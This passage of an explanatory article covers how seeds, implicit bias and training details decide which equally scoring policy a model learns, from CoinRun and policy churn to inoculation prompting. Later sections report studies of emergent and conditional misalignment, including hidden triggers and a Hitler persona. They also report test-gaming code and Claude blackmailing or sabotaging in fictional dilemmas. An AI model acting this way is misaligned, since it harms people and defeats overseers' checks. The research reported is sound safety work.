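A model's ordinary score was only weakly correlated with its reliance on stereotypes (rank correlations of 0.21 and 0.08). So a developer who picked the most accurate model would not reliably get one that relied either less or more on stereotypes than the others. In the pronoun task, models that shared a pretraining run tended to resemble one another, which suggests that part of the difference between models arose before fine-tuning.

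How much the models differ also depends on the stress test. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on held-out images, 2.4 points on heavily pixelated images, and 0.2 points on photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The copies made about the same number of mistakes on those photographs, but often different ones, and two copies typically gave different answers for 51% of the photographs.

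### Language models trained from different seeds

More recent studies of language models have found both stability and large differences. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) pretrained the Pythia models from nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training was generally very similar across seeds, apart from a few outlier runs.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared how models trained with different seeds predict the next token (a word or part of one). Early in training, the models' predictions rapidly became more alike, then less alike. Later, the larger models' predictions slowly became more alike again, but the smaller models' never did. The models also agreed more reliably on frequent words than on rare ones. Larger models may therefore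 differ less from one another, at least on ordinary text.

Averages over ordinary text can hide differences in particular abilities. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that on some tasks, some seeds produce models that succeed and others produce models that fail, so few models score near the average. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied Pythia models with ten seeds per size and found that such abilities appear suddenly, when a model learns the attention patterns a task needs, which determine which earlier words the model draws on. Larger models are more likely to succeed, but size alone doesn't determine whether a given run will.

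In the largest of these seed studies, *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small language models that differed only in their seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. The training text described an artificial world of 5,175 cities through statements such as the distance between two cities, but never gave any city's coordinates. Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on the new task of giving the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The stress test used examples that mixed cities from the two groups.

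The models' final pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another, but their best accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. On new questions of the familiar kind, the median accuracy was 89%, and models that never learned to answer the mixed questions scored as well as models that learned to. Choosing the models with the lowest pretraining loss hardly helped. Only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalised best, about as many as the one or two expected from picking 27 at random.

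However, most of the models did similarly badly. Yang and Park put 216 of the 278 in their lowest group, whose accuracy on mixed questions was at most about 20%. A researcher who trained only five models would have had more than a one in four chance of getting all five from that group, and might then have concluded that the seed made little difference.

Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of their models 14 times each, changing only the seed. Runs that started from the same pretrained model usually generalised alike. Models that had generalised well or badly continued to do so, and the fine-tuning seed made a large difference only to those near the borderline between the two.

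In the same study, training two bad models to copy a good model's internal representation of the text raised their accuracy on mixed questions to 28% and 27%. Training them to copy its outputs instead made their predictions more like the good model's but left their accuracy at about 7%. The internal differences therefore affected what a model could learn next, even where they were barely visible in its ordinary outputs. Copying representations also raised the accuracy of Pythia models with 160 million parameters on unfamiliar two-step questions to 40.3%, compared with 25.6% for a control.

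Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, by an amount that depends on the seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports on models fine-tuned five times on the same data with different seeds. Every run produced a model that gave more harmful answers than the original. The results varied most for a small Llama model, whose harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. One run would have been enough to show that fine-tuning did damage, but not to compare two methods whose scores differed by 0.05.

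Some surprising forms of generalisation are quite regular. In "emergent misalignment", training a language model to give harmful advice on one subject leads it to give harmful answers on others. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter users excessively. They varied settings such as the learning rate and the amount of data, and compared how often each model misbehaved on the subject it was trained on and on another subject. For each of 14 pairs of subjects, after a standard rescaling of the percentages, a single straight line fitted to the results for all five models explained at least 90% of the variation.

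The lines were less accurate for models not used to fit them, typically explaining 67% of the variation in unsafe advice and 94% in flattery. OLMo also spread unsafe advice from extreme sports to medicine much less readily than the other models did. Mukherjee and colleagues show that quite different training runs can generalise in much the same way, but they didn't vary the seed alone, so their results don't directly measure its effect.

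*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports a way to predict, before fine-tuning begins, where misalignment will spread. In all twelve settings tested, the fine-tuned model tended to behave worse on prompts that were closer to the training prompts in the original model's internal representation. The spread in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to the spread in the next, and developers need to measure it for the model and behaviour they care about.

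### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example for agents comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right end. Going to the coin and going to the right therefore earned the same reward.

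Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal.

Measuring this requires a comparison, because an agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved.

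| Player | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that only moves right, with or without jumping | 55.50% |
| Agent trained with the coin always at the end | 59.13% |
| Agent retrained to seek the coin | 71.70% |

The trained agent's 59% is only slightly better than the simple program's score, so it is not good evidence of partial success. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the agent gained those few points by avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. The retrained agent used a method that their company was promoting, but its result is still useful evidence of what an agent that seeks the coin can score.

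Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour with several random seeds, so retraining from new seeds would not have shown that the reward allowed two quite different policies. A seed study can only reveal differences between policies that the training method reaches, and this method kept reaching the one that goes to the right.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins only in the rightmost fifth of the level. Other tasks need more variety. In a maze where the reward was cheese near the upper right corner, the agent kept using the location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

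### Choosing training levels by regret

Moving the coin is an easy fix if you already suspect that the agent is ignoring it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find useful levels without knowing in advance which wrong goal to look for.

Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for finding cheese, which is in the top left corner in 99% of mazes. A policy that always goes to that corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops once a policy is within 0.01 of the best possible average may end with this one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result for returns between 0 and 1. If the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, some policy within that tolerance pursues the wrong goal perfectly.

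Their remedy relies on regret, which is how much less a policy $\pi$ earns in a level $\theta$ than the best policy for that level:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. A second program, the adversary, searches for levels in which the current policy has high regret, and the agent trains on those. If the mouse always goes to the corner, the adversary chooses mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The mouse's regret there can be close to 1, so the mouse can no longer ignore the cheese and still score well.

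A policy that can see the whole level could in principle act optimally in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within $\epsilon$ of that minimum therefore has regret of at most $\epsilon$ in every level, and so at most $\epsilon$ on average over any mixture of those levels it meets after training.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three small maze games. With ordinary random sampling, training succeeded in two of the games only if about 10% of levels separated the goals, and in the third only if about 1% did. In the game where the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of levels separated the goals. The strongest method succeeded in all three games when only one level in 100,000 did, but it used the exact best score for each level, which is rarely available in practice.

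A version that had to estimate the best possible score did worse than random sampling in one game. In that game the agent collects keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. Training levels mostly had many chests and few keys. The rare levels with few chests were more useful, but the agent seldom did well in them by chance. Because the program used the best score so far as its estimate of the best possible score, it underestimated the regret.

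The guarantee also holds only if the reward is correct in the rare levels and the adversary can reach them. If every available level has the coin at the end and the adversary can't move it, an agent that just goes to the right has zero regret.

### Did the agents have the wrong goal?

The term "goal misgeneralisation" implies that the agent has a goal. But the CoinRun agent might instead follow a rule that doesn't distinguish the coin from the end of the level, or it might only have a set of reactions that worked in training. The agent's behaviour would differ depending on which of these descriptions is correct.

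| Description of the agent | What it predicts in new levels |
|---|---|
| Its goal is to get as far right as possible | It goes left when that is the only way to get further right |
| It responds to features shared by the coin and the end of the level | It may go to either, or show no preference between them |
| It only has reactions, such as moving right and jumping at obstacles | It gets stuck when it has to go left first |

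Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, and it kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. This is strong evidence against a goal of reaching the wall. But an agent that wants to get as far right as possible and one that simply keeps moving right would both do this. Armstrong and colleagues' simple program would also have carried on through the wall, and nobody would say that it had a goal in any useful sense.

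The maze agents are better candidates for having a goal. After training with the cheese in the upper right corner, they still found their way to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. A habit of moving up and right would often fail, because the route through a maze may first lead away from the corner. We can therefore predict an agent's path through many new mazes by assuming it is trying to reach the corner, but not from a short list of reactions.

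Even so, looking inside such an agent may not reveal a single goal. The CoinRun agent had two parts: an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward during training. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the end wall, and adding a coin didn't noticeably change this. But when the agent was able to pass through the wall, the actor moved it away from those positions. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's values would have predicted that it would stop at the wall.

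An agent trained to find a yellow line in a maze could learn to seek either the colour or the shape. When Langosco and colleagues offered such an agent a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek investigated this in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) by training more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze.

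The agents receive images as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels, so an agent can find a yellow line using either. Most of the first 100 agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that those agents were looking for green and others were looking for red. In a test with a red line and a green line on a black background, the agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference.

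Several agents also had no preference between the red line and the yellow gem, but still reached one of them efficiently. Nothing in training had required these agents to tell the two objects apart, so it would be misleading to say they had chosen the wrong goal. Colour channels explain only part of the agents' preferences, since an agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for just 56% of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line.

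Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If such agents appear once in 512 runs, a study with ten runs has about a 2% chance of finding one.

Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test for whether an agent has a goal. It compares how probable the recorded behaviour would be if the agent were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed table of reactions. In a small grid, the test correctly classified paths that led efficiently to the wrong place as goal-directed. But the researchers generated those paths themselves instead of taking them from a trained agent, and they concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. The test therefore doesn't settle whether the CoinRun agent has a goal.

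Langosco and colleagues describe the key-collecting agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible, which fits its habit of gathering far more than it needed. But the game displayed the keys it had already collected in a corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of a game trying to reach those pictures. An agent with that goal would have no reason to do this if it could tell the pictures from real keys. We would expect this mistake if the agent followed a rule of moving toward anything that looks like a key.

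## What decides which of the tied policies training produces?

The rewards in the key-collecting game did not single out the policy that the agents learned, so something else in their training must have determined it. The code may contain a rule for choosing between equal values. The result can also depend on the numbers the learner starts from, the order in which it processes its data and the actions it happens to try. The learning method may also have an implicit bias, a tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that score equally well. The robot courier is simple enough to illustrate each of these.

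### Why a courier might end up on the bridge

The courier's two roads are both worth 2, but the bridge gives half of that reward as the courier turns onto it, while the tunnel gives all of it at the far end. Suppose the courier uses Q-learning with every estimate starting at 0 and a learning rate of 1, so each new estimate replaces the old one. At the junction, the courier takes the road with the higher estimate and tosses a coin if they are equal.

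If the first toss sends the courier over the bridge, the bridge's estimate immediately rises to 1. The tunnel's estimate is still 0, so the courier takes the bridge on every later trip. If the first toss sends it into the tunnel, the tunnel's estimate stays at 0, because the turn itself earns nothing and the table doesn't yet contain the reward at the far end. The courier then has to toss again on its second trip, and the tunnel's estimate rises to 2 only if that toss also favours the tunnel. The courier therefore ends up on the bridge with probability 3/4, although neither road is better.

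This preference is an implicit bias of the method. Each Q-learning update carries a reward back by only one step, so a road that pays early gets ahead of one that pays late. Changing a single detail of the training changes the result:

| Change to the training | What the trained courier does |
|---|---|
| None | Always takes the bridge (probability 3/4) or always the tunnel (1/4) |
| Update the table after each trip, from the last step back to the first | Always takes the bridge (1/2) or always the tunnel (1/2) |
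| Start every estimate at 5 instead of 0 | Tosses a coin on every trip |
| Take a random road now and then during training | Tosses a coin on every trip |
| Replace the coin with a list that puts the tunnel first | Always takes the tunnel |

With high starting estimates or occasional random choices, the courier keeps trying both roads until both estimates are exactly 2, so the tie-breaking rule then decides every trip.

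Exact equality is possible here because the rewards are fixed and the learning rate is 1. In a neural network, two estimates are hardly ever exactly equal, so the rule for ties seldom applies. The choice then depends on differences too small to affect the return, and can depend on when training stops. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes such a case with two actions of equal value.

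For example, suppose two slot machines always pay 1, and a learner with a learning rate of 0.1 updates its estimates for them in turn. The estimates start at 0 for machine A and 0.01 for machine B. The first update raises A to 0.1, above B. The next two raise B to 0.109 and then A to 0.19. The machine updated last always has the higher estimate, so the learner's preferred machine changes with every update, even though both estimates are approaching 1.

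### Policy churn

Schaul and colleagues found that agents with neural networks also change their preferred actions very often. They studied two such agents on 15 Atari games. DoubleDQN is a version of the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns Q-values with a neural network, and R2D2 is a larger agent. They compared each network with a copy from one update earlier and counted the states from the agent's stored experience in which the highest-valued action had changed. They call this change "policy churn".

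In a typical run of DQN, a single update changed the preferred action in about 10% of states, even though each update of DoubleDQN uses only 32 recorded steps. DQN makes about ten million updates during training, so its preferred action changes about a million times in the average state. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states, and the median guess was 1,000.

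Much of this change does not improve the policy. Late in training on Pong, when performance was stable and arguably optimal, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states. An agent can change its preferred actions like this without losing points if the set of optimal policies is large. In the four-by-four grid, two optimal policies can disagree in all nine tied cells, which is 60% of the cells the agent moves from.

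Long after an agent had mastered the small game Catch, most churn happened in states where the action gap was zero, meaning the best actions were tied, and churn became steadily rarer in states where the choice mattered. In Catch, the agent moves a paddle under a falling ball, so its exact moves matter little while the ball is still high up. The game has few enough states that the researchers could compute the true Q-values.

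Ties seem to explain only part of the churn in the Atari games. In many of these games, several joystick actions do the same thing, but giving the agent all 18 actions in every game, including redundant ones, hardly affected the amount of churn. When the researchers listed every action three times, the agent did not switch mainly between the copies. Most switches in the Atari games were between actions with different effects.

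That experiment rules out interchangeable actions as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of tie. In the grid, moving right and moving down have different effects but the same value. Small action gaps also contribute to churn. Advantage Learning, which widens the gaps by lowering the values of worse actions, substantially reduced churn.

Replacing the deep network with a linear model also reduced churn sharply, but holding the training data or the learning targets fixed made little difference. Schaul and colleagues conclude that churn probably requires both noisy updates and a network in which every update can change the values in every state.

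Churn also affects what an agent learns next, because a change in its preferred action can lead it to new states. DoubleDQN normally takes a random action 1% of the time, but in many games it learned well without random actions. When it also chose its actions using an older copy of its network, which removed most of the churn from its behaviour, performance collapsed in most games.

In *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, Tang and Berseth (2024) found churn in other kinds of agent too, including those that train a separate network to choose actions. In such agents, unintended changes in the values alter the policy, and the altered policy affects how the agent learns its values. To limit this, Tang and Berseth penalised changes in a network's outputs for states outside the current batch. The penalty improved learning in most of their tests. In a task with a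 simulated four-legged robot, an agent with networks four times the usual width scored 4,917 with the penalty and 3,014 without it.

Reducing churn helps even though churn is useful for exploration, because exploration needs far less churn than DQN produces. Schaul and colleagues found that an agent could act on a copy of its network refreshed only about every 1,000 updates and still get most of the exploration benefit.

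Churn makes it harder to explain a trained agent's individual choices. If the Pong run had stopped one update earlier, the agent would have preferred a different action in about one state in twenty, with no visible difference in its score. An explanation of one of those choices would have to mention when training stopped.

### Learning from early mistakes

The CoinRun agents went right whatever the random seed, so chance doesn't decide every tie. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, worked out mathematically which of infinitely many optimal policies one training method produces. The method, policy gradient, repeatedly adjusts the numbers that define a policy in the direction that most reduces its cost.

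A drone that should hover over a marker gives a two-dimensional example. Its state $x$ consists of its distances east and north of the marker. If nobody steers it, it drifts from $x$ to $Ax$, where $A$ is a 2×2 matrix. The controller adds a correction $Kx$, where $K$ is another 2×2 matrix, so the next state is

$$x' = Ax + Kx$$

The cost is the sum of the drone's squared distances from the marker over a run of $H$ steps. Corrections add nothing to this cost, so the best controller brings the drone to the marker in one step.

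Suppose every training run starts one metre east of the marker, at $(1,0)$. The first column of $K$ sets the correction for a distance east, and the second column for a distance north. A controller is optimal in training if its first column exactly cancels the drift from $(1,0)$. Its second column can contain any numbers, because a drone that goes straight to the marker is never north of it. Infinitely many controllers are therefore optimal.

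Policy gradient starts with $K=0$, and the second column it learns depends on the drift. In still air, the drone moves only when the controller moves it, so every training run stays on the east–west line, where the distance north is 0. The controller multiplies the second column by this distance, so the column has no effect on the cost in these runs. Its gradient is therefore zero, and it keeps its starting value of 0. If the drone later starts one metre north of the line, the trained controller makes no correction and the drone stays there for the whole run.

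Now suppose the drift swaps the two distances at every step. An uncorrected drone goes from one metre east to one metre north and back again. The untrained controller makes no corrections, so the first training run visits both positions, and the second column starts to affect the cost. With the learning rate that Razin and colleagues use in their proof, and an even number of steps $H$, a single update gives

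$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\frac{H}{H+2} \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

From the east, the drift takes the drone to $(0,1)$ and the correction of $(0,-1)$ brings it to the marker. The training loss is now as low as possible, so learning stops. From one metre north, the drift takes the drone to $(1,0)$ and the correction removes most of that distance, leaving it $2/(H+2)$ metres from the marker. That is about 17 centimetres for runs of 10 steps and 2 centimetres for runs of 98.

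Both trained controllers score perfectly in training, but only the one trained with the swapping drift can handle a northern start. It learned this because the untrained controller had let the drone drift north. Once trained, it flies the drone straight from the east to the marker and never goes north, so watching only the finished controller on its training task would not reveal how it learned to handle a northern start.

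Razin and colleagues prove more general versions of both results. If a state is at right angles to every state visited in training, the learned controller makes no correction there. For systems that pass through every direction in turn, like the swapping drift, the controller's action in unseen directions gets closer to the best one as the runs get longer, and matches it in the limit.

They also prove that policy gradient learns something about unseen directions in typical systems, which they represent by filling $A$ with random numbers. On average, a single small update does better in those directions than an optimal controller that ignores them. But the guaranteed improvement is tiny, only about 0.06% in their measure of error for two dimensions and two steps. Their experiments suggest that the effect is less limited than what the theorem guarantees, and also occurs with non-linear systems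 and neural networks.

In ordinary regression, if many linear models fit the data perfectly, gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Policy gradient does not always find the smallest optimal controller. For the drone, that controller has zeros in its second column, and policy gradient finds it in still air but not with the swapping drift. A rule that describes the implicit bias of one kind of training may therefore fail for another.

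### The same answers can teach different lessons

Developers can influence what a language model learns from the same answers by changing the instructions that accompany them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics questions with answers in Spanish and all capital letters. The model learned both habits and carried them over to ordinary conversations.

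They then repeated the training with the same questions and answers, but added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to each example. When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered in English, still often in capitals. When they trained with an instruction to use capitals instead, and again removed it afterwards, the model answered in Spanish without capitals. The researchers call this inoculation prompting because they request a trait during training to prevent it later.

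When the training prompts include the instruction to answer in Spanish, a model that always answers in Spanish fits the examples as well as one that does so only when told to. Fine-tuning produced a model that behaved much more like the second. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish answers less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* puts this idea into mathematical form. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures how far an instruction $s$ accounts for an answer $y$ to a question $x$ by comparing the original model's probabilities with and without the instruction:

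$$\log \pi_0(y\mid x, s) - \log \pi_0(y\mid x)$$

Suppose the original model gives a Spanish answer with probability 0.001 normally and 0.9 when told to speak Spanish. To make that answer nearly certain, training has to raise its probability about a thousandfold without the instruction but only about 11% with it, so the model has much less to learn about Spanish when the instruction is present.

Several experiments support this account. Tan and colleagues taught a smaller model, Qwen, that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish, then found that "You are Bob." inoculated it against Spanish. A similar association between Alice and capital letters had a weaker effect. In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions that elicit a behaviour strongly before training also prevent it better afterwards. The correlation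 was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases. The fifth used a model that did not follow the instructions to begin with.

The method also works on more serious behaviour. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can cause emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this misalignment by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training, and the model still learned to write insecure code. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on programs that cheated by working only for the test case they were shown. When the training instructions explicitly asked for such programs, the model later cheated less and solved more problems correctly than after ordinary training on the same programs.

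Small changes in wording can matter a lot. In an experiment on flattery, Wichers and colleagues found that telling a model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way.

### When the unwanted behaviour comes back

A model that behaves well without the instruction may have learned to misbehave whenever a prompt resembles its training prompts, not only on request. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested this with models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. The GPT-4.1 models gave almost no harmful answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were harmful when the researchers added wording about preparing a class. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

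In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that led it to identify as Hitler in 31% of its answers to questions in a certain format. Inoculating it during training with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying almost eliminated these answers in most runs. But when they used that instruction after training, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters sometimes brought the persona back.

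The random seed strongly influenced which prompts made the models identify as Hitler. With the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never did and others did 90% of the time. Training had left open which features of the instruction should trigger the behaviour, and runs that differed only in their seeds produced models with different triggers.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports similar triggers in models that learned to associate bad behaviour with an invented word. Telling the models that the word did not apply, or replacing it with English synonyms, often still produced the behaviour, though results again varied widely between seeds. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) looks for a better predictor of such behaviour than a prompt's wording by comparing the model's internal activity under the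 new prompt with its activity under the training prompt.

Training a model on its own answers can reduce the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for wrong answers. When they tested the model with the same instruction, 11.6% of its answers to the standard questions were harmful if it had trained on its own trivia answers, compared with 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Similar or opposite instructions no longer triggered harmful answers in the model trained on its own answers. Of two other models compared, the approach helped only one.

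### Teaching a model why

Developers can also keep the demonstrated choice the same and change the reasons given for it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried this at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4. In fictional dilemmas where the model could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, it did so in 22% of cases.

The researchers first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples of similar dilemmas in which the AI always declined to do wrong. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then produced new answers to the same kind of dilemma by telling the model to think about ethics, honesty and human oversight, and removed those instructions before training. The AI still declined in every example, but discussed its values more often. Training on the best set of these answers lowered the rate to about 3%.

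In the next dataset, users described their own difficult situations and the AI gave them careful advice, but the AI itself faced no dilemmas. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of the improved dilemmas, which had lowered the rate to about 1%. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader test of its behaviour.

| Training data | Rate of bad actions in the dilemmas |
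|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Dilemmas in which the AI declines | 15% |
| Dilemmas in which the AI declines and says more about its values | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | 19% |
| Advice to users, complete | about 1% |

The final rewriting, in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave), mattered most for the advice data. Kutasov and colleagues take the results as evidence that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrating the behaviour alone. This is plausible, but the rewriting could have changed the advice as well as the reasons for it. The comparison between the first two sets of dilemmas is cleaner because the AI declined in both, although those answers may have differed in other ways.

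The researchers also think that the model's earlier training helps determine what it does when safety training leaves a situation open. Most of Sonnet 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations without the tools available to the AI in the dilemmas. They suggest that the model relied instead on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In one test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

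To test this idea, they trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. The stories were not specifically about blackmail or the other tests. With a large set of these texts, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. This training changed the model's starting point for learning to act as an assistant, much as different starting estimates change which road the courier learns to take.

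### Causes and reasons

An agent's training history can explain why it has its policy, but that history need not be the agent's reason for acting. The courier that crossed the bridge after its first coin toss and never tried the tunnel prefers the bridge because of that toss. But after training, it has no record of the toss, only a table that values the bridge at 2 and the tunnel at 0. If we count an agent's estimates as its reasons, the courier takes the bridge because its table wrongly rates the tunnel as worthless.

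A courier that has tried both roads and takes the bridge only because its code lists it first makes the same trip. Both couriers have an optimal policy. We need to know their estimates as well as their histories to tell that one is acting on a mistake and the other is just picking.

The cause of an agent's preference can also be its reason for that preference. The surcharge is both if the grid agent learns to estimate it from experience and avoids the changed cell because of that estimate.

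The cause of the behaviour is harder to identify in a language model that can write out reasons. Kutasov and colleagues used "reasoning" to mean the explanation the model writes for the user, and none of these datasets included a separate internal reasoning trace. Their experiments show that training on better explanations can make a model behave better. They don't establish that when the trained model declines to blackmail someone and explains why, the explanation led it to decline. The same training could have taught it to decline and to give good explanations as two separate habits.

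## Can training be made to settle on one known policy?

A designer can change the objective so that only one policy is optimal, and the choice between tied policies no longer depends on a coin toss or a stopping time. The usual method is entropy regularisation. The designer chooses a reference policy, such as one that takes every action with equal probability, and training subtracts a penalty from the reward when the agent's action probabilities differ from the reference policy's.

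### How the penalty breaks ties

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}_s(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

It is 0 if the two policies agree in state $s$ and positive otherwise. If the reference takes the courier's two roads equally often, a courier that always takes the bridge has a divergence of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, at the junction. Training then maximises

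$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(R(s_t,a_t) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}_{s_t}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big]$$

The constant $\tau$, called the temperature, sets the size of the penalty.

For a single decision, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy by setting the derivative of this objective to zero. The result multiplies each of the reference's probabilities by $\exp(R/\tau)$ and rescales them to add up to 1. In a longer task, a Q-value takes the place of the reward:

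$$\pi_\tau(a\mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(Q_\tau(s,a)/\tau\big)$$

This "softmax" policy resembles the Boltzmann-rational one, with $1/\tau$ in place of $\beta$, but it also depends on the reference, and $Q_\tau$ counts future penalties as well as future rewards. These Q-values satisfy a Bellman equation in which a smooth formula replaces the maximum:

$$Q_\tau(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_\tau(s'), \qquad V_\tau(s) = \tau\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q_\tau(s,a)/\tau}$$

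The equation has only one solution, for the same reason that the ordinary Bellman equation does. Ordinary Q-values leave the choice between tied actions open, but the softmax formula gives every action a definite probability, so exactly one policy is optimal.

Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, and reach the same conclusion. Suppose two policies with different frequencies tied for the best penalised score. A third policy with frequencies halfway between theirs would also have a total reward halfway between theirs, but its penalty would be smaller than their average. It would therefore beat both, which is impossible. The argument works only with frequencies, because averaging the action probabilities instead need not give a penalty smaller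 than the average.

### What happens as the temperature falls

The penalised policy is unique but not quite optimal, because it has some chance of taking any action the reference might take, including bad ones. Lowering the temperature makes those bad actions rarer. In finite tasks, the policy approaches a single limit as the temperature approaches zero. Müller and Cayci identify this limit as the highest-return policy with the smallest total divergence from the reference, with each state's divergence weighted by how much time the agent spends there.

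Because the total covers the whole course of action, a tie in one state can depend on what comes later. Suppose a robot stands before two doors, each leading to a room with three exits. In the left room, only one exit leads to a prize worth 1, while in the right room all three do. The doors are tied because the robot can get the prize through either one. Assume the reference is uniform and the discount factor is close enough to 1 to ignore.

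In the right room, the robot can use all three exits equally often, as the reference does, without penalty. In the left room, it must always use the same exit, so its policy has a divergence of $\log 3$ from the reference. At low temperatures, the left room is worth about $1 - \tau\log 3$ and the right room 1. The softmax formula divides this difference by $\tau$, so the temperature cancels out and the odds of taking the right door approach $e^{\log 3} = 3$. The probabilities approach 1/4 for the left door and 3/4 for the right.

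Taking the doors equally often would give a total divergence of 0.55, all of it from the left room. Always taking the right door would give 0.69, all of it from the choice of door. The minimum is 0.41, reached by taking the right door 3/4 of the time and the left door 1/4. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the odds of taking the right door are $3^\gamma$ to 1, so for $\gamma = 0.9$ the robot takes it 73% of the time.

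Counting routes gives the same answer. Four routes lead to the prize, and the robot takes each with probability 1/4. Three of them go through the right door, so it uses that door with probability 3/4. In any task without randomness or discounting, the limiting policy chooses among complete optimal routes in the same proportions as the reference policy. In the four-by-four grid, a uniform reference policy therefore leads to each of the 20 shortest paths being chosen with probability 1/20.

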